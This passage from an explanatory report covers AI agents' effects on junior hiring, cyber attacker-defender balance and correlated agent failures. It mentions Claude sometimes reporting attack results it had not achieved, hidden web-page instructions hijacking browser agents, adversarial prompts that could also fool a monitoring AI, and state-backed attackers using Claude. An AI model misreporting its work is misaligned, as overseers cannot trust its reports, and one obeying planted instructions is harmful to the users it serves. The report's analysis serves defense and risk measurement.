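None of these studies isolates the effect of agents. Exposure scores from 2023 mostly describe what a chatbot with added software could do, and the gap for young workers had already reached 15% by July 2025. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub software projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, which means much of the spread of coding agents came after most of the gap had opened. The gap grew by roughly 0.47 points a month on average up to July 2025 and 0.36 points a month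 over the next eleven months, so these figures don't yet show agents accelerating the decline.

### Who gets more out of an agent

The evidence about who benefits from agents is more direct. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each person's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who has never programmed can therefore count as an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts, and a senior engineer counts as a beginner when asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language.

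Users with more expertise got much better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and hard evidence, such as a passed test, confirmed it. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions by the agent and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's led to five actions and 600 words.

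A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. This is fairly good evidence, at least for programming, for the hope expressed in the white paper that agents would make rare expertise more widely available. The accountant no longer needs a programmer to write the script, but still has to know how the accounts should balance.

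Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes well may make the user look more competent. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, value and subject matter, which helps account for experts choosing different tasks but doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the results afterward.

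The study can't cover people who don't use Claude Code, and some of the biggest inequalities are probably in access. About half of the tool use tracked in *How are AI agents used?* was in the United States, with around 20% in Western Europe and 5% in China. Those figures are based on downloads from a repository that mainly serves Western users, so they understate use elsewhere, perhaps by a lot. *How are AI agents used?* also found that software tools made up 67% of published agent tools and 90% of downloads. This fits the white paper's point that people in some occupations will benefit long before others because agents become useful for their work first.

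There is less evidence on how agents affect small firms compared with large ones. A firm with ten developers would pay about $103,000 a year for its main coding tool if it spent as much per developer as the software company in He and colleagues' study did by April 2026. A large company would pay the same per developer but could more easily afford months of experiments before seeing gains. Still, the price might appeal to a small firm that would otherwise have to hire another developer. To see which effect is stronger, researchers would need to compare what firms of different sizes spend on agents and what they earn from them.

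Anthropic's findings look less encouraging for young people given the decline in junior hiring. People who know their field get more out of agents, and they usually learn it by working in it. A graduate who can't get a first job can still use Claude Code at home, but will more often do so as a novice.

### What employers could do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both helped to measure the effects of AI on work, though this doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined exposure scores from a paper by OpenAI researchers with usage data from Anthropic.

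Eloundou and colleagues said that recommending specific policies to governments was outside the scope of their paper, but they pointed to earlier work on education, worker training and the safety net. Which of these a government should choose depends partly on why junior hiring has fallen, which is disputed. If remote work explains most of the fall, better management could reverse much of it, but Lambert and Schindler think more dramatic policies would be necessary if AI were mainly responsible. Governments would also need to know whom to help. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which groups and places are most exposed and which could best adapt to job losses.

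A duty for employers would be closer to the seven practices in the white paper. It would have to cover both employers that use finished agents and employers that deploy their own, since both affect workers in much the same way.

Such a practice could start with the employer notifying staff which tasks would change, and when, before it gave an agent a large part of someone's job. The employer would then consult them, which could also make the agent safer because staff know about awkward cases that a short trial might miss. Eloundou's annotators had trouble judging jobs they had never done. Finally, the employer would offer training for the work that remained. Anthropic's results suggest that people should learn the subject before they learn to program, and that a working knowledge brings most of the benefit. An investigator could check all of this by asking for the written notice, a record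 of the consultation and the training budget.

These measures help only people who already have jobs. Suppose a firm hires 16 graduates this year after hiring 20 last year, and dismisses nobody. The four people it would otherwise have hired get no notice, consultation or retraining, because neither they nor the firm know who they are. Yet ADP's records suggest that most of the change has happened this way. A useful practice would therefore cover recruitment as well. An employer could record how many entry-level jobs it offers before and after it introduces agents, and set aside some work and some senior staff time for training juniors. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* similarly recommends that employers redesign hybrid work around training, mentoring and collaboration. This would be worth doing whether AI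 or remote work turns out to explain the decline.

An employer acting alone would bear a cost that its competitors could avoid. Training juniors pays off when they become seniors, but a rival can wait and then hire them away. In the earlier example, if poaching cut the value of a trained senior from 100 to 60, a junior would be worth 30 instead of 50, and the firm would have less reason to hire one. A training levy on the whole industry, or a public subsidy for entry-level jobs, could share the cost, which one firm can't do by itself. A single employer also can't give small competitors the money to run agents, or support graduates who never found a job anywhere.

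A single firm also can't tell whether hiring 16 graduates instead of 20 is part of a larger pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed payroll records for millions of people to find the gap, and even then they had to guess from job titles which workers AI was likely to affect. If employers reported their entry-level hiring and which tasks they had given to agents, a statistics agency could compare firms that adopted agents with similar firms that didn't. The comparison would be imperfect because early adopters may differ in other ways, but it would measure the use of agents directly.

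## Shifting balances between attackers and defenders

Agents can take over the work of both breaking into computer systems and guarding them. Shavit and colleagues expected some tasks to be much easier to automate than others, and this unevenness matters most where two groups work against each other. Many protections work only because an attack takes a certain amount of human labor. People rarely state this assumption when they design a protection, so they may not notice when it stops being true.

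The white paper's example is cybersecurity. Human staff still do much of the work of detecting and responding to attacks, and they can keep up because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. If agents took over most of the attackers' work while monitoring stayed hard to automate, attacks would multiply and computer systems would become less secure. If agents instead made monitoring and response cheaper than launching new attacks, defense would become cheaper and easier. Shavit and colleagues thought it very difficult to predict the net effect in any one domain.

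In a footnote, they add that agents are also new targets for attackers. A company that buys an agent to sort its security alerts also has to secure the agent, which an intruder might fool or take over. If many companies buy the same agent, one flaw could expose them all.

### When alerts outnumber reviewers

Suppose a security team can review 200 alerts a day and receives 100. Attackers then start using agents, and the number of alerts rises tenfold.

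| | Alerts a day | Review capacity | Unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Only attackers automate | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Defenders automate a little | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Defenders automate a lot | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0 |

With capacity for 300 reviews a day, the team is 50% more productive than before but now misses most of its alerts. Because it started with spare capacity, a fivefold increase, to 1,000 reviews a day, would be enough to keep up with the attackers' tenfold growth. The spare capacity also hides the problem at first. Alerts could double to 200 a day and the team would still review them all, so a manager who watched only the backlog would not notice the increase.

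Reviewing an alert also doesn't guarantee catching an intruder. If one alert in 100 is a real break-in, the higher volume of 1,000 alerts a day includes ten break-ins. A team that reviews 300 alerts at random misses seven of them on average. An agent that reviews all 1,000 but fails to recognize one break-in in ten still misses one a day. That is worse than before agents, when there was only one break-in a day and careful staff could catch it.

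The team can also reduce the number of attacks that reach it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises starting by taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it. If that halved the alerts from 1,000 to 500, a team that can review 300 would leave 200 unreviewed instead of 700.

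Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a reason to prefer prevention to detection. They model an arms race in which attackers and defenders both use AI that keeps improving. Removing a dangerous possibility altogether protects against every later attacker, however capable, while detection has to improve each time the attackers do. They also find that connected firms spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrative, so it supports the case for prevention better than any estimate of how much to spend.

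### What happens when both sides grow

In the alert example, the outcome depends on which side automates faster. But the balance can shift even if both sides improve at the same rate.

Scholars of war usually define the offense-defense balance as a ratio of costs. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change with how much both sides invest.

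Their cyber model concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Each side searches independently, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. As long as neither effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect to end up with

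S = A × (N − D) / N

zero days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. The next table shows the results for a system with ten flaws. Its last column applies Glaser and Kaufmann's idea of a cost ratio.

| Effort by each side | Zero days the attacker can expect | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero day, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 63% |
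| 5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 111% |
| 10 | 0 | Not possible |

As attackers and defenders both search more for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides tend to find different ones. Once both search a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker few to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps along a border but a large enough one can cover all of it.

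Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both attackers and defenders, so which side they help depends partly on where the two sides start. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. AI tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender, because a flaw both have found is no longer a zero day. In the long run, they expected defense to win if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

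That condition may be hard to meet while agents are also writing much of the software. If the number of flaws doubled to 20 and both sides kept their effort at 8, the attacker's expected zero days would triple from 1.6 to 4.8. Slow repairs can do as much damage. With ten flaws and the same effort, a defender who fixed only half of what it found would also leave the attacker with 4.8. Haigh advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them.

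Some contests may never come to favor the defender. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example, a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If 80% of interceptors hit, two out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, so the attacker keeps benefiting as the numbers of missiles and interceptors grow together.

### Giving defenders a head start

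Shavit and colleagues call their proposed investment in defensive technologies "differential technological development". They cite *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which proposes influencing the order in which technologies arrive. A government or research funder might delay a technology that raises a risk, and speed up others that defend against the risk, make the technology safer or replace it. The paper uses low-emission energy as an example of how timing can limit harm. In a forum post about the paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and his co-authors credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

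This strategy requires someone to predict what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. This is harder in cybersecurity, because an AI model that finds flaws for a defender can find the same flaws for an attacker. Funders can still favor tools that mostly help defenders, such as software that writes and tests fixes, but for the flaw-finding model itself, the main choice is who gets it first.

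Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows how much it could matter which side gets a new model first. Suppose both sides start with an effort of 2 against ten flaws, and the model raises the effort of anyone who has it to 8. Attackers can expect 6.4 zero days if they get it first, but only 0.4 if defenders do. Once both sides have it, attackers can expect 1.6, the same as before the model existed.

A long enough head start could give defenders a more lasting advantage. If they had time for two searches, and each found and fixed 80% of the remaining flaws, 0.4 flaws would be left on average. Attackers who then got the model would find about 0.3 of these on average. This is an optimistic case because it assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the second search doesn't tend to miss the same flaws as the first.

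### Cyber evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI models' ability to carry out attacks has grown very fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the longest cyber tasks that models can complete alone with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. That raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

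These estimates are uncertain because the set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI relied on experts' guesses for the length of many others. AISI also limited how much text a model could process per task, which made results comparable but understated what the models could do.

By December 2026, AISI needed a much harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 23 completed runs by the two Astra models, with a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

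In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded against a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. If human time were the only limit, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations, similar to the tenfold rise in the alert example. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the attackers had to do more checking because Claude sometimes reported results it had not achieved. More recently, AI-assisted attacks have targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

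Defenders have made gains too. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and software maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Two British government pilots helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

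### Why capability tests don't measure the balance

A test like AISI's pits a model against a network, but the balance depends on what attackers and defenders can each do and how much it costs them. The $168 figure is part of the attacker's cost in one simulation. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio also depends on the defender's cost, and nobody knows how much extra security spending would have stopped the Astra models or made each success ten times as expensive.

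The simulated network had automated defenses but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Haigh said the results don't show whether a model could evade a capable security team. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error started them further inside the network than AISI intended, as Mathur explains. A real attacker would first have to get into the network and find a way around the safeguards.

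Other features of the test may make the models look weaker than they are. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organizations exposed to AI that can find longstanding weaknesses. So the test doesn't show that AI now beats real defenders, or that poorly defended companies are safe.

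Counts of repaired flaws have the opposite gap, because they cover only the defender's side. Fixing 1,000 flaws is a much bigger achievement if there were 1,200 than if there were 100,000. Researchers could better estimate the balance by comparing how quickly defenders repair flaws with how quickly attackers exploit them, or by tracking the share of attempted break-ins that succeed and the cost of each success. AISI is adding active defenses to its simulations, which should also help.

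### Thresholds and access to the strongest tools

Developers have done much more about this effect than about adoption races or job losses. Their measures appear mostly in frontier safety policies and release decisions rather than in agent guidance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The High threshold is close to the white paper's concern that the number of human attackers would no longer limit attacks. A developer can test whether a model reaches this threshold before release and then decide which safeguards the model needs.

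On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organizations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to extend access and loosen the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak program.

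The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI's later results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI kept a similar arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Ukrainian outlet UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the public version has stricter limits than the one AISI tested and that users need separate verification for its cyber functions.

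These are effectively recommended practices, though they aren't called that. OpenAI has to carry them out, and an outsider could check whether it tested the model, what rating it gave and who received access.

One company's release decision can affect the balance between attackers and defenders because very few companies control the strongest cyber tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy suggests that an attacker without Astra could not use an older model instead. A company can also give early access to people who maintain widely used software, and each repair they make protects everyone who installs it. No single company can limit job losses in the same way. If OpenAI refused to sell an office agent, an employer could buy another company's, and the effect on jobs would come from ordinary use that the developer had intended.

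But a company can only delay attackers' access to these capabilities. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Once an open model has caught up, OpenAI's access rules no longer keep that level of capability from attackers. Defenders have to use the delay to fix their systems, which will be harder for a hospital with old computers and two IT staff than for a bank. The hospital may also take longer to get verified access, so a rule meant to favor defenders could mainly help large organizations.

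The thresholds also measure only what a model can do. If defenders became much better at repairing flaws, a model rated Critical might do little harm, while a weaker model could still be dangerous to organizations that had fallen behind. This choice has a practical reason: OpenAI can test its own model but can't inspect every hospital's network. Still, regular evidence about defenses would help it decide how long to restrict a model.

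### Fraud and automated applications

Developers also have thresholds for help with biological weapons, where the danger could again come from a few very capable models. Fraud is harder to control this way, because writing a convincing message doesn't require a rare capability. Suppose a scam brings in $500 each time it works and works once in 1,000 attempts. If each attempt takes $2 of a person's time, 1,000 attempts cost $2,000, so the scammer would lose money and has no reason to try. If an agent can make each attempt for five cents, 1,000 attempts cost $50 and the scammer makes $450.

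Banks could restore some of it. If a bank blocked nine in ten of the payments, 1,000 attempts would bring in $50 on average and the scammer would only break even. But the shift toward defense that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe may never come for fraud. They left phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access or information, for later work. Fraud looks more like the missile example than the zero-day one, because a software company can repair a flaw once for all its customers, while each potential victim has to recognize a scam separately, and new scams keep appearing.

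The white paper's attributability practice could help a little by making it easier to trace an agent to the criminal who runs it. But Shavit and colleagues admit that some victims never get a chance to identify the agent.

Agents can also overwhelm an institution with legitimate applications. A charity might receive 100 grant applications a year and have the staff to read 200. If applicants start using agents to write them and the total rises to 1,000, the charity, like the security team, has more to review than it can handle. It also has a harder time telling which applicants are serious, because writing an application used to take effort. No cyber threshold would have prevented this, and withholding the newest model wouldn't help, since an older one can write a good application.

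The charity could limit each verified person to one application. If the 1,000 applications came from 250 people who sent four each, the charity would receive 250, only 50 more than it can read. An identifier linking each agent to its user would make this limit easier to enforce, but applicants would lose some privacy. The charity could require such an identifier, but it doesn't develop, deploy or use the agents, so none of the seven practices is mainly its responsibility.

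## Correlated failures: why many agents can fail together

If many companies buy the same security agent and one trick fools every copy, their failures are correlated. Agents can fail at the same time or in the same way, and one can happen without the other. A power cut stops many agents at the same moment, while a hundred hiring agents that reject the same good applicant, weeks apart, fail in the same way.

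Shavit and colleagues thought correlated failures could be more dangerous in agents than in other AI systems, because people may give agents more power to act. A company could try to protect itself by buying some of its agents from another developer, but how much this helps depends on what causes the failures.

| Cause | Example | Would another developer's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data and methods | Agents from several developers all leave the same news article out of their recommendations | Only if its training differs in a way that matters |
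| Adversarial inputs that work on several models | A hidden instruction on a web page hijacks every agent that reads it | Only if the instruction doesn't work on the other model |
| Shared infrastructure | An internet outage stops thousands of agents | Only if it runs on separate infrastructure |
| Agents that influence each other | One agent reports a wrong price and others act on it | Not by itself |

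The white paper links the first cause to "algorithmic monoculture". The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends it to systems that are merely similar, such as two models trained on the same data.

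Shavit and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that an adversarial prompt which corrupts one language model can also corrupt others with similar training. The same text might also hijack a second AI system meant to monitor the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes similar vulnerabilities in browser agents from two companies, Perplexity and Opera. In 2025, security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could act as a command to Perplexity's agent, Comet. The similarity doesn't show that one malicious page would have hijacked both agents.

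### Why the average failure rate hides the danger

Suppose a company runs N agents, and each has a probability p of failing on a given day. The company should expect Np failures a day, whether or not the failures have anything to do with each other. How much the number varies from day to day depends on r, the correlation between the failures of any two agents. If the failures are unrelated, r is 0. If the agents always fail together, r is 1. The variance of the number of failures is

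Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent agents. Correlation adds r × p(1 − p) for each agent paired with each of the other N − 1. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, so even a small r matters in a large fleet.

With 1,000 agents and a 1% failure rate, the company should expect ten failures a day at any value of r. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically differs from ten, is about 3 when r is 0 and about 32 when r is 0.1.

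Running more agents barely helps when their failures are correlated. When r is 0, the standard deviation of the share of agents that fail drops from 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 agents to 0.01 points with a million. When r is 0.1, it drops only from 3.16 points to 3.15. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar result for the largest losses, showing that agents that share a foundation model carry a risk that remains however many agents are added.

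The variance also leaves out how bad the worst day could be. In each of these fleets, an agent fails on about 1% of days:

| Fleet of 1,000 agents | Most days | Bad days | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | About 10 failures | None that stand out | – |
| Frequent clusters | No failures | About 110 failures | 1 day in 11 |
| Rare collapse | About 9 failures | All 1,000 fail | 1 day in 1,000 |

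The second and third fleets both have an r of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 32, but a company could probably cope with 110 failures more easily than with 1,000.

Someone who tests one agent once a day can't tell these fleets apart, because that agent fails on about 1% of days in all of them. To estimate r, a tester has to run at least two agents under the same conditions and record how often they fail together. The probability that both fail is p² + r × p(1 − p). With a 1% failure rate (p = 0.01), both fail on one day in 10,000 if the agents are independent and on about 11 days in 10,000 if r is 0.1.

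Even watching the whole fleet may not reveal the risk of a collapse. The third fleet would probably go 100 days without one, so its record would look almost the same as the independent fleet's. Short trials in an adoption race have the same limitation.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that nearly all of the 30 agent products it covers rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, though Chinese developers mostly run their own models. It warns that a service outage, a price change or a loss of safety in one family could affect many products. Nine of the 30 explicitly let users choose between model providers, which could make it easier to switch. But 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, so agents with different models may still share other components.

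The Index counts products rather than users, so it can't be used to estimate how much work would stop if one model family failed. Concentration also has an advantage, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models.

A company that uses several providers reduces the damage from an outage at one of them, but it is less likely to escape mistakes that their models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, the study checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer.

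| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face (an AI platform) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages measure whether two models that both fail do so in the same way, not how often they fail together, so they are not values of r. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others and people might choose it too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

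More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes. On HELM, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, and coming from the same company added 6.6.

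A buyer may not be able to tell how similar two models are from their names. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity, so auditors should compare how the models behave.

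*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures something closer to r, the correlation between two agents' right and wrong answers to 50 questions. The average was 0.68 for agents that used the same model and 0.40 for agents that used different ones. A group of N equally good forecasters with correlated errors is worth about

N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent forecasters. Ten agents on the same model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones, and ten agents on different models about 2.2. Using different models helps, but at a correlation of 0.40 even an enormous group would be worth only 2.5 independent forecasters. In the paper's simulated market, ten agents on the same model were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone.

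Part of this correlation is probably because some questions are harder than others, which would make even unrelated models fail on the same ones. The cause matters less to a company that relies on the agents, because it gets several wrong answers at once either way. The correlation could be much lower in a job where most failures are random errors.

Other measurements are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But two forecasters who give an event a 30% chance will have the same large error if it happens, even if 30% was a sensible estimate, so some of the correlation comes from the unpredictability of events. The paper also notes signs that some answers had leaked into the models' training data.

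In tests on fixed facts, shared errors make voting less useful. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 real models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote also included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

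Developers face the same problem when they use AI to check AI. Suppose a writer, a reviewer and a tester each miss a certain kind of security flaw 10% of the time. If they miss it independently, 1 in 1,000 such flaws gets past all three. If they always miss the same flaws, 1 in 10 does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that three AI systems built on the same model could be much closer to the second case. This matters for companies like the one He and colleagues studied, where AI both wrote and reviewed most of the proposed changes.

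There is some evidence that this happens in code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes work by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who repeated a classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. They had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program in three programming languages. A substantial number of the failures occurred in more than one version.

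*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. It warns that a shared language model could turn the agents into "a single hidden bet", and suggests using several foundation models and adding conventional software that doesn't depend on a language model. Conventional software may be the better protection if capable language models are becoming more alike.

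*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Misleading information moved prices five to seven times further from their proper values than random noise alone did. Real markets have features that could weaken or strengthen this effect, so the result is better evidence about the models than about how often a crash would occur.

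### The same applicants, rejected everywhere

Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that two firms can both hire worse people after switching to the same, more accurate algorithm.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and only one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's own evaluators have a 50% chance of recognizing her, and an algorithm that both firms can buy has a 70% chance. If the method a firm uses misses her, it ranks her too low for that firm to hire her, whether the firm chooses first or second. The firms choose in random order, and their own evaluators judge independently of each other and of the algorithm.

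| A firm's chance of hiring her | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The algorithm is the better choice for a firm whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their own evaluators. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 75% to 70%, because the firm that chooses second gets the same ranking as the first and has no separate chance to notice her. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two software firms.

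If only one firm used the algorithm, the candidate would have an 85% chance of being hired, but the other firm would gain by switching to the algorithm too. An accurate enough algorithm would also solve the problem. If it were 80% accurate, both firms could use it and still do better than with their own evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general result. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if neither used it. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

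*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss from monoculture in a related hiring market and concludes that it doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But a small total loss could still include a large loss for particular applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They divide the observed rate of such failures by the rate that chance alone would produce. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5% of applicants get rejected by all three. If 25% are actually rejected by all three, the ratio is 2. If all three employers use the same system and the same criteria, 50% are rejected by all three and the ratio is 4. With only one employer the ratio is always 1, so an audit of a single firm can't detect the problem.

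Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on credit and census records to test whether shared data makes systemic failures more common. In some sets, all the models learned from the same records, while in others each model learned from different records of the same type. Models that shared training data generally failed the same people more often, even though their error rates were almost identical to those of the other models.

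Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. In tests with photos of faces, models built on a shared foundation model failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of their one small dataset, while the foundation model had learned from far more images.

Kim and colleagues ran a hiring simulation with newer language models and real résumés. In one version, 20 firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been rejected correctly because they were unsuitable for the job.

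A more realistic version, in which each firm had one job and each applicant could take only one, had mixed results. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, because the people the model favored had several offers to choose from. For firms, using one randomly chosen model was the worst of the AI options, and using the latest model from each AI company was the best. The latest models made similar mistakes, but fewer of them.

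In the simulation, monoculture also reduced the benefit of applying for more jobs. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when firms decided at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. This smaller benefit reduces the disadvantage of people who don't have time to send many applications, but it also means that someone the model ranks low has little to gain from applying elsewhere.

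### How failures spread from one agent to another

Agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they rely on each other's work. A purchasing agent might read the wrong price in a supplier's list and pass it to a budgeting agent, which then cancels a different order. Shavit and colleagues thought agents might even spread some failures deliberately, since they can communicate directly.

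How far a failure spreads depends on R, the average number of further failures each failure causes. If R is below 1, one initial failure produces about 1/(1 − R) failures in total, or two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, a single failure can spread through much of the network.

Nagaraj and Lee's model has a similar threshold. Dividing agents into separate groups can keep a failure from spreading, as can making them different enough that an attack on one doesn't work on another. Neither measure removes the risk from a foundation model the agents all share. The model also includes agents that copy each other. If agents defer to each other more under stress, their failures become correlated even without a common fault or outside event.

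*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for systems of several agents, found that 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the system finished without an error message but the result was wrong. The next agent in a chain has no obvious reason to reject such a result. *MAESTRO* also found that failures depended partly on how a system interpreted and passed on incomplete results, although this doesn't show how far a typical error travels.

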